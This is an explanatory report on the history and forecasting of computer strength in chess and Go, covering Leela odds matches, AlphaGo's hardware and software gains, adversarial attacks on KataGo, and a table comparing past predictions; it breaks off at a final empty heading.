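In 2005, the year when unaided humans won their last known game, human-machine teams were still ahead of machines alone. That year the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could consult any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, the machine that had easily beaten Adams, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. There is no agreed date for when the teams' advantage ended, but a human partner has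 less to contribute as programs make fewer mistakes.

Games on equal terms reveal little about the present gap between humans and computers, because humans almost never win or draw. Handicap games reveal more. At "knight odds", for example, the computer starts without one of its knights. This handicap was once more than enough for a grandmaster to win. In 2020, David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1 at knight odds.

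Leela's developers then trained a network specifically for these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. In three earlier matches against grandmasters under similar conditions, a version of Komodo had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, also lost heavily to Leela at knight odds. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura expected a whole rook to matter more than it did.

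| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for the human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

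People do much better with more time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela at knight odds, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move. The match was eight games long (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

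The largest test at slow speed took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money and safeguards against cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321 on the human scale. With the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50 in blitz, almost 600 points higher. Many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

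From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at tournament speed, Leela is evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The games were against rated humans, and the Swedish list had included no such games since 2000. But the estimates measure Leela's strength with a piece missing, and nobody has established how many rating points a missing piece is worth.

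The most recent contest, in March 2026, offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players had to avoid serious mistakes throughout with only a few seconds per move.

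The top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, when programs drew most of their games against each other. Results at knight odds changed far more. Komodo lost 5–1 in 2020, but Leela beat Lenderman by a wide margin in 2024. Much of that change came from networks and search settings designed for odds games, so it reflects a newly trained skill as well as any gain in general strength.

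## The historical record in Go

Chess programs took nine years to get from their first tournament win over a grandmaster to a match win over the world champion, while the equivalent step in Go took nineteen months. AlphaGo first beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015, and it beat the top-ranked player in May 2017. In March 2015, the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional.

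### Why chess methods failed

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position, compared with 35 in chess, and about 150 moves for a typical game, compared with 80. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply of alpha-beta search multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and six in chess. In Go, a machine a thousand times faster would search only two and a half plies deeper.

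Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) argue in *Go-bot, Go* that evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle than the number of moves. A chess program can get a useful estimate of a position by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture the group it belongs to. Strong players judge this from long experience and a sense of the whole board, and nobody turned that judgment into a formula. Without a good evaluation function, a program that searches deeper just reaches more positions that it misjudges.

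Nick Wedd kept a record of public games between people and leading Go programs. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, he notes that extra processing power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although processors kept doubling in power every two years. In chess, the three doublings over that period would have added roughly 200 rating points at the long-run rate.

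### Monte Carlo tree search

Around 2005, researchers began to judge Go positions by playing random games from them, a method that requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. The program makes random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this thousands of times. If its side wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move B, it rates A higher.

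Monte Carlo tree search uses these random games to decide which parts of the game tree to explore. In the version that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, the program repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves to a position at the edge of the tree.
2. From there, it plays random moves for both sides to the end of the game.
3. It adds the result to the record of every position on the path back to the start.
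4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step, as in AlphaZero's search, the program balances moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried, so it searches promising lines much more deeply than others. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins, which is usually safer than the move with the highest win percentage. A move that won 7 random games out of 10 may just have been luckier than one that won 65,000 out of 100,000.

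Programmers later put back a little knowledge of the game. They biased the random moves, for example toward those that save stones from immediate capture, and gave programs small patterns of stones with suitable replies.

The new method also made faster hardware useful again. Each additional random game makes the program's estimates slightly more accurate, and many processors can play these games at once. Wedd dates the change to 2006, when programmers introduced UCT, a widely used form of the method. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on a 9 by 9 board. Programs were still far behind professionals on the full 19 by 19 board.

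### The record of handicap games

Handicaps make it possible to measure a program that is much weaker than its human opponents. Wedd treats each amateur rank as worth one stone and each professional rank as worth a third of a stone, so that a professional 9 dan is equal to an amateur 9 dan. He values a handicap of n stones at n − ½ amateur ranks. A program that beats a professional 9 dan with a four-stone handicap has therefore played at about amateur 5½ dan.

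The table applies this conversion to notable results from the list of matches on computer-go.info. HandTalk won two of its three games and AlphaGo won four of five against Lee Sedol. The programs won all the other games in the table.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap in stones | Implied amateur rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainee professionals, about amateur 6 dan | 11 | 6 kyu |
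| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, professional 5 dan | 7 | 1 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, professional 6 dan | 5 | 3½ dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | None | At least 6⅔ dan |
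| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | None | At least 9 dan |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, professional 9 dan | 3 | 6½ dan |
| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon, professional 9 dan | 2 | 7½ dan |
| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | Ichiriki Ryo, professional 7 dan | None | At least 8⅓ dan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie, professional 9 dan | None | At least 9 dan |

Most rows are based on one or two games, and nearly all are wins for the programs, so they make the programs look stronger than they were. In June 2012, for example, Joanne Missingham, a professional 6 dan, gave Zen four stones and won. Wedd also warns that the human ranks come from rating systems that differ considerably.

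Progress before AlphaGo was uneven. Programs gained about six ranks in the twelve and a half years to mid-2010, then more than four in the next twenty months. In matches played over a bet, John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. By then Zen was playing at about amateur 5 dan.

After that, the handicap stayed at four stones for three years. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues described the leading programs as very strong amateurs and acknowledged that progress had slowed. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

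How smooth progress in Go looks depends on the timescale. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined several areas of computing, including Go, and found that improvements tended to be small and to form a fairly smooth curve "on the scale of years". From the end of 1997 to March 2012, Go programs gained about ten ranks, or 0.7 a year. During that period, they gained almost nothing from faster hardware for several years, then improved quickly after adopting a new method.

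### Neural networks and AlphaGo

Late in 2014, programmers started using convolutional neural networks to suggest moves. These networks look for the same local patterns everywhere on the board. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains that this suits Go because the rules are the same at every point, captures depend on neighboring points, and rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the rules.

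AlphaGo used two networks for the work that AlphaZero later did with one. A policy network proposed likely moves, and a value network estimated who would win. Silver and colleagues trained them in three stages.

First, a policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games it was not trained on, compared with 44% for the best earlier networks. Next, a copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

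The value network came last, and training it was harder. At first it memorized the results of the human games, because successive positions in one game differ by a single stone and share a result. Silver and colleagues solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it needed 15,000 times less computation.

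During play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. In a tournament between programs, the single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games. When its opponents had four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

AlphaGo then played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games, which had shorter time limits. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0. Lee's win was the only one by a human in AlphaGo's official games.

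Three games are too few to establish that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke Jie. Grace makes the case indirectly, using a version DeepMind announced in October 2017 that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke Jie. If the earlier version could win more than 11% of its games against him, the newer one should win more than half. This inference depends on ratings carrying over from one opponent to another, as the Elo formula requires.

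### What the hardware contributed

In his February 2016 blog post *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the AI researcher Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo's result was less sudden than it looked. He pointed out that its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, or GPUs, which run neural networks quickly. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while one or two people at Facebook had built its main rival in neural-network Go.

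Silver and colleagues measured how much the hardware mattered by running the same program on different machines, with two seconds per move.

| Ordinary processors | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Hardware alone raised the rating by 987 points. This took the same software from the level of a strong amateur to well above that of Fan Hui, a professional rated 2908 on this scale. More than half of the gain came from adding a second GPU, probably because a single one was too slow for the search. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling.

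More search still improved play, however. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes a later program modeled on AlphaZero, reports that doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 points to the final version's rating.

Brundage observes that AlphaGo running on one GPU was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Crazy Stone was rated 1929 in the tournament, 252 points below that version of AlphaGo, although the comparison is rough because Crazy Stone had five seconds per move. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3140, 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. If the software improvement is counted first, software accounts for 252 points of that gain, or 21%, and hardware for the rest.

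Reversing the order gives a very different answer. Crazy Stone did not use GPUs, so adding them would not have helped it. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo without either network, on a machine with 48 CPUs, and its rating fell to 1457. The hardware was valuable mainly because the networks could use it, so, as in chess, no single percentage describes how much of the improvement came from hardware.

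AlphaGo also used its compute differently from Deep Blue. It examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue did in its match with Kasparov, even though its hardware was about 7,500 times as powerful by Thompson and colleagues' rough estimate.

Thompson and colleagues converted the results of human-computer Go games into European ratings, on which one amateur rank is worth 100 points. They fitted a line to the whole record, as they had for chess, and found an average gain of 84 points, or 0.84 ranks, a year since the 1970s. This is close to the 0.7 ranks a year in Wedd's record before 2012.

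| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating gain per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Gain from ten times the compute | 242 | 246 |
| Share of variation in ratings that compute explains | 88% | 49% |
| Typical error of the fitted line, in points | 180 | 396 |

The slopes for chess and Go are almost the same, but partly by coincidence, since a rating point means something different on each scale. The greater scatter in Go is more informative. The trend line averages years when extra compute helped little with years when it helped a great deal, so a forecaster in 2005 could not have predicted the later slope from the earlier data. As in chess, the typical error equals nearly five years of progress.

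The growth in compute is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues report that the compute used by Go programs has risen a hundred-billion-fold since 1990, but also that it doubled every year. Thirty yearly doublings would give only about a billionfold increase.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

In January 2016, David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. The strongest published programs had played at amateur level for years, and AlphaGo won all but one of its games against them.

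Brundage replied that the rivals had already started to improve. Facebook's Darkforest gained two or three ranks within a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule, and that a forecaster should have expected some of this lead once a large company devoted so many people and machines to the problem.

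AI Impacts has not published an estimate of the jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes chess among its 21 case studies but not Go, though AI Impacts has proposed studying Go. The investigation's formula can still be applied to the figures above.

Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points on their scale, so AlphaGo's lead of 1,211 points over Crazy Stone was about 5.3 ranks. Programs had gained 0.7 ranks a year up to March 2012, when Zen first won with four stones, and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about 3.6 years later. The discontinuity is

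5.3 / 0.7 − 3.6 ≈ 4 years

Games against people suggest a smaller discontinuity. AlphaGo's rating was 232 points above Fan Hui's, or about one rank. On Wedd's scale, that puts it near 7⅔ dan, about two ranks above Zen in 2012, which is no more than the old trend would have produced by the time of that match. Its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol five months later puts it near 10 dan, about two years ahead of the trend. All of these estimates fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

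The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. AlphaGo was an enormous jump relative to the trend from March 2012 to March 2015 alone, when there was almost no progress. AI Impacts' method would not count a return to the earlier trend as a jump, but in 2015 nobody could know whether that trend still applied.

AlphaGo's departure from the trend was larger after it had passed the best humans. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat an earlier version 100–0. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5135. If that rating is on the same scale as the 3140 of two years earlier, AlphaGo gained nearly nine more ranks, or about twelve years of progress in two. That would be a discontinuity of ten years. The figure is probably too high, because it relies on games between versions of AlphaGo,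 which can exaggerate gains.

According to Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. He concludes that small technical steps can produce large steps in ability. Brundage would largely accept the same facts, but he concludes that people should have adjusted their forecasts for the extra hardware, data and effort.

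They disagree partly about whether to measure progress against time or against compute and effort. To adjust their forecasts for AlphaGo's resources, outsiders would have needed to know what DeepMind was spending, and the company kept even the match with Fan Hui private for more than three months.

Brundage saw the hardware results as a warning. The gap between a strong amateur and a professional is small enough that one program can cross it by running on more machines. He suggests that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same methods on faster computers might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in a single step. That would have been a larger hardware overhang than in chess.

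Other programs needed about a year longer than AlphaGo. Zen won with a three-stone handicap in March 2016, with a two-stone handicap in July, and without a handicap against a professional by the end of the year. The methods DeepMind had published in January helped these programs improve. People still won some games against them. In June 2017, a month after Ke Jie's defeat, DeepZenGo won one game and lost one against professionals in a world championship. The crossing took less than two years for AlphaGo, but players who could face only the other programs would have seen a slower one.

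### Blind spots in superhuman programs

Ordinary games between people and the best programs are now as one-sided in Go as in chess. Thompson and colleagues rate the leading human player, Shin Jinseo, at 3,800 Elo, which is 1,335 points below AlphaGo Zero. Under the Elo formula, a player that far behind should score about one point in 2,200 games.

People can nevertheless beat superhuman Go programs by a method that has little to do with ordinary playing strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, a free program and one of the strongest in the world. The opponent learned to exploit groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo does not recognize that such a group is in danger until the opponent captures it.

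The attack could still beat KataGo even when the program examined 10 million continuations per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the attacker, after further training, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from the new attacks. Another attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move.

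The later attackers won less often than the original attacker had against an undefended KataGo, so the defensive training helped. But each round of defense dealt with the attacks the developers already knew, and further training of the attacker produced a new one. The new attacks used rings of a different size with different shapes inside them, which human players handle easily.

Self-play probably helps explain how a program can become so strong and keep such a weakness. When both sides misjudge rings, neither exploits the other's mistake, so the training games do little to correct the error. Ratings have the same limitation because they average a program's results over the opponents it happened to meet, and hardly any of those opponents were looking for this flaw.

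Go programs had similar weaknesses long before neural networks. In 1995, HandTalk beat two players of about amateur 6 dan who gave it 13 stones, which implies a level of 7 or 8 kyu on Wedd's scale. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player (5 kyu), gave the commercial version 20 stones and won, after studying its mistakes over many games. Against him, HandTalk played at about 24 kyu, some 17 ranks lower, although the commercial version may have been weaker to begin with. Wedd thought that such tricks became harder to find once programs used Monte Carlo methods, because their play is partly random.

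From the record in Go, we can date to within a year or so when programs passed the best humans in average strength. There is no such date for worst-case strength, meaning a program's results against an opponent who has searched for its weaknesses. By that standard, the May 2024 version of KataGo had not reliably passed even a skilled amateur who knew the right attack. Volunteers have continued to help train KataGo and contributed another very strong network in April 2026. A higher rating from ordinary games would not show whether that network can defend its ring-shaped groups of stones.

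## How forecasts for chess and Go turned out

For almost sixty years, people tried to predict when machines would beat the best players at chess and Go. Most guessed, or argued from how hard the game seemed to program. A few extrapolated the trend in past results. Their record shows how much trends in machine strength helped forecasters before the outcome was known.

### The first forecast and Levy's bets

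In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the wording, which made an exception in case the rules barred computers from the title. Simon based the prediction on recent programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The best chess program of the time played at about the level of a beginner. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon made the prediction.

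John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, made a more modest forecast in August 1968. After losing a casual game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, he told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls offering to bet £500 against it, more than half his annual salary of £895. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, joined the bet about a year later. He wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought this would be unfair to Papert and held him to ten.

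Levy won the bet in 1978 when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½. He avoided short-term tactics and made plans whose benefits would appear only beyond the depth the program could search. He lost only the game in which he deliberately chose a sharp, risky opening. He then bet another opponent $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match for five more years, and won that too. Deep Thought beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted, at the end of 1989, 11 years later than McCarthy had forecast.

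McCarthy told Levy that he didn't mind losing their bet. He had expected an intelligent program to win it for him, but the progress had come from brute force, meaning fast search guided by little chess knowledge. In a newsgroup message, *John McCarthy and computer chess*, mclure (1981) reports that even Ken Thompson, who worked on brute force, thought the method might have hit a "brick wall". The following year Thompson published his first matches between versions of Belle, in which every extra ply still brought a large gain.

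### Levy's straight line

Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov*, plotted programs' ratings in events against people by year and fitted a straight line. In the museum's interview and a 2016 HuffPost UK column, *The Games Computers Play*, he recalled that the line had pointed to 1997 as the year a program would first win a match against the world champion. The first such win did come in 1997.

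An older document, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X* (Whitley, 1993), gives a different year. It describes Levy's graph as it appeared in a 1991 book by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn. The graph used ratings from 1967 to 1985, and its projected year was 1994.

The line more likely showed the earlier year. Whitley wrote four years before Deep Blue's victory, when nobody could know which date would turn out better, while Levy was remembering a success long afterward. The ratings also fit 1994 better. American ratings from the period include 1529 for Mac Hack VI in 1968, 2040 for Chess 4.6 in 1978, 2200 for Cray Blitz in 1981 and 2363 for Belle in 1983. A line fitted to these four ratings rises by about 54 points a year and reaches 2900, roughly the champion's level on the American scale, in about 1993.

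Both dates could be genuine if Levy's article set a higher target than the book did. At that slope, three years correspond to only about 160 rating points. Either way, a straight-line forecast made eleven years in advance was off by at most three years.

Levy did not rely on the line for his own forecasts. In a 1989 survey, he guessed that a computer would beat the champion in 2014. He judged Deep Blue to be 150 to 200 points weaker than Kasparov in 1996, and did not expect IBM to close the gap in the fifteen months before the rematch. He explained that too many people had predicted faster progress than actually occurred. His doubt was reasonable, since programs gaining 54 points a year would have gained only about 70 in that time. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan also expected Kasparov to win easily. After the match, in Simon and Seirawan's *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997),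 he called the defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

### The 1989 survey

The survey is the best record of what experts expected in chess, because it includes all the answers and predates the result. Levy and Newborn's book lists the estimates of 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Whitley reports a mean of 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", and a median of about 2000. Hsu, Deep Thought's designer, said 1994, and Kaufman said 1995. The median was three years too late, about as accurate as Levy's line, although the experts answered three years closer to the event.

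Robert Hyatt, who developed Cray Blitz, had predicted that a computer would beat Kasparov in 2000. When Whitley asked a chess newsgroup for forecasts in March 1993, four years before Deep Blue won, Hyatt changed his answer to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent two years puzzling over how a program should judge a pawn that has a clear path to the far side of the board but no neighboring pawns to protect it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search deep enough to find out. He concluded that programs would need better chess knowledge to beat Kasparov, and that this was further away than most people had thought.

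Others in the discussion asked whether "defeat" meant a game or a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, so he was right about the game and 23 years too late about the match. Paul Rubin agreed about the game but said "never" for the match, reasoning that no champion would accept one once the machines had started winning. Steven Edwards had bet that a program would reach the champion's level by the end of 1995, and he lost by less than a year and a half.

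### Forecasts from computing speed

The builders of Deep Thought had unusually good information about the two things a hardware-based forecast needs: how many rating points each doubling of speed adds and how fast the next machine will be. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes their plan for a successor that would examine a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. If the known relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would be rated 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. They expected that, with other improvements, it would beat him, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

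Kasparov disagreed. In January 1988 he had said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one ten months later. He now conceded that a machine of the planned speed might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!"

Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, considers how strong a machine could be within five years of 1990. Chips that doubled in speed every year would be about 30 times faster, and a thousand processors working together might contribute another factor of 250. The machine would then search 7,500 times as fast as Deep Thought. Robinson's "naive extrapolation" of Thompson's results put the value of a doubling at only about 40 points for programs rated above 2500, so the predicted rating is

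2500 + 40 × log₂(7500) ≈ 3015

Robinson calls this world-class strength, but warns that a machine with such an unbalanced style might fail against the deep positional play of the best humans.

The Deep Thought team had assumed twice Robinson's gain per doubling of speed, since 800 points for a thousandfold increase is about 80 points per doubling. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, eight doublings faster than Deep Thought, which the team rated at about 2600. The team's assumption predicts a rating of about 3250 for Deep Blue, and Robinson's predicts about 2920. On FIDE's scale, which ran about 100 points lower, the predictions are 3150 and 2820. Regan's estimate from Deep Blue's moves is 2850, give or take 190, which fits Robinson's assumption but not the team's. IBM had also given Deep Blue much more chess knowledge, so speed alone may have added even less than the total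 gain suggests.

Both forecasts were far too optimistic about hardware. IBM's 1997 machine had a fifth of the speed the team had planned for 1992, and about a nineteenth of the speed Robinson thought possible by 1995. A trend line of rating against year avoids this problem because its slope already reflects the average pace at which programmers got faster machines.

After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions in the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. He compared the experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and the other from improvement per year. He used the comparison to judge whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, and placed it among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. In the 2005 interview, he was more definite that Kasparov had still been slightly stronger.

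### Forecasts for Go

Before 2006, faster computers barely improved Go programs, so extrapolating from hardware would not have helped forecast their progress. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times suggested that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Wei repeats the prediction in *Notch one more for computers*.

Also in 1997, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (Ball, 2012) reports that Tromp won the deciding match in 2010 and lost a rematch to the program Zen in January 2012.

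Tromp might have lost the bet if Zen had played in 2010. According to computer-go.info, Zen had reached 3 dan on the online server KGS in 2009 and should have been able to beat him, but its author did not enter it. Cook also had to play the first two games on a computer in the playing room, and the two men had agreed that hardware worth up to $5,000 was reasonable. Most people who gave an opinion beforehand expected Tromp to win.

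Hsu turned to Go after his success in chess. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years, using the same brute force as Deep Blue. His argument ran as follows:

1. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply in Go multiplies the work by about 14, the square root of the roughly 200 moves available.
2. A further shortcut abandons a line when one side would still be well ahead after skipping a turn. This reduces the multiple to about the fourth root, or 4, which is below the figure of 6 for chess without the shortcut. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could therefore search 12 plies ahead in Go, as Deep Blue did in chess.
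3. Working out which stones the opponent can capture might take between a thousand and a million extra positions at the end of each line.
4. Hardware could supply a factor of a million: 100 from fitting a faster Deep Blue on one chip, 100 from combining 480 such chips, and 100 from ten more years of improvement in chips.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, within the ten years Hsu had forecast. Hsu had doubted that Monte Carlo search would play a significant part in beating the best humans, but AlphaGo used it together with neural networks. AlphaGo's hardware was far less than a million times as powerful as Deep Blue's.

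In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the recent progress from Monte Carlo methods and concluded that programs would pass the best humans in four years. By Ball's figures, Zen rose from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. At that pace it would have reached 9 dan in 2015, the year Yamashita had forecast. The slower average pace since 1997, about 0.7 ranks a year, leads from amateur 5½ dan in March 2012 to 9 dan in 2017.

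For the next three years, the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals. Someone who repeated the calculation in March 2015, using the same rate of 0.7 ranks a year, would have forecast 2020, which was less accurate than the earlier forecast despite the longer record.

In 2014, after his program Crazy Stone had beaten a professional with a four-stone handicap, Rémi Coulom guessed that a win without a handicap was maybe ten years away, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui without a handicap the following year. Early in 2015, Michael Bowling, who had led the work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

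Levy had been telling people since the 1990s that Go would take until about 2035. He explains in the HuffPost column that strong players often say one side has "better shape" but cannot define or measure it. He reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from experts.

The next forecast was easier because DeepMind had already announced AlphaGo's result against Fan Hui. An expert quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely" that superhuman play was within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two months later.

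### The forecasts compared

In the table, the match wins over Kasparov in 1997 and Lee Sedol in 2016 count as beating the best humans. Grace prefers 2017 for Go, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which would change the Go errors by one year.

| Forecaster | Made in | Method | Event | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Judgment | Computer is chess champion | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
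| McCarthy | 1968 | Judgment | Program beats Levy at chess | By 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Levy | 1968 | Judgment | Program beats Levy at chess | Not by 1978 | 1989 | Correct |
| Levy | 1986 | Line of rating against year | Program beats chess champion | 1994, or 1997 as he recalled | 1997 | 3 years too early, or none |
| Kasparov | 1988 | Judgment | Program beats a grandmaster | Not before 2000 | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
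| Median of 43 experts | 1989 | Judgment | Program beats chess champion | About 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Levy, in the same survey | 1989 | Judgment | Program beats chess champion | 2014 | 1997 | 17 years too late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Rating against speed | Program beats chess champion | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Robinson | About 1990 | Rating against speed | World-class chess machine | By 1995 | 1997 | 2 years too early |
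| Hyatt | 1993 | Judgment | Program beats chess champion | 2010 to 2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |
| The New York Times | 1997 | Judgment | Program beats humans at Go | About 2097 | 2016 | 81 years too late |
| Tromp | 1997 | Judgment | Program beats Tromp at Go | Not before 2011 | 2012 | Correct |
| Levy | 1990s | Judgment | Program reaches champion level in Go | About 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
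| Hsu | 2007 | Calculation from planned hardware | Program reaches champion level in Go | By 2017 | 2016 | Correct, by another method |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Line of strength against year | Program passes best humans at Go | About 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | Judgment | Go win without a handicap | About 2024 | 2015 | 9 years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | Judgment | Superhuman Go | By 2020 | 2016 | Correct |

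### Whether extrapolation beat judgment

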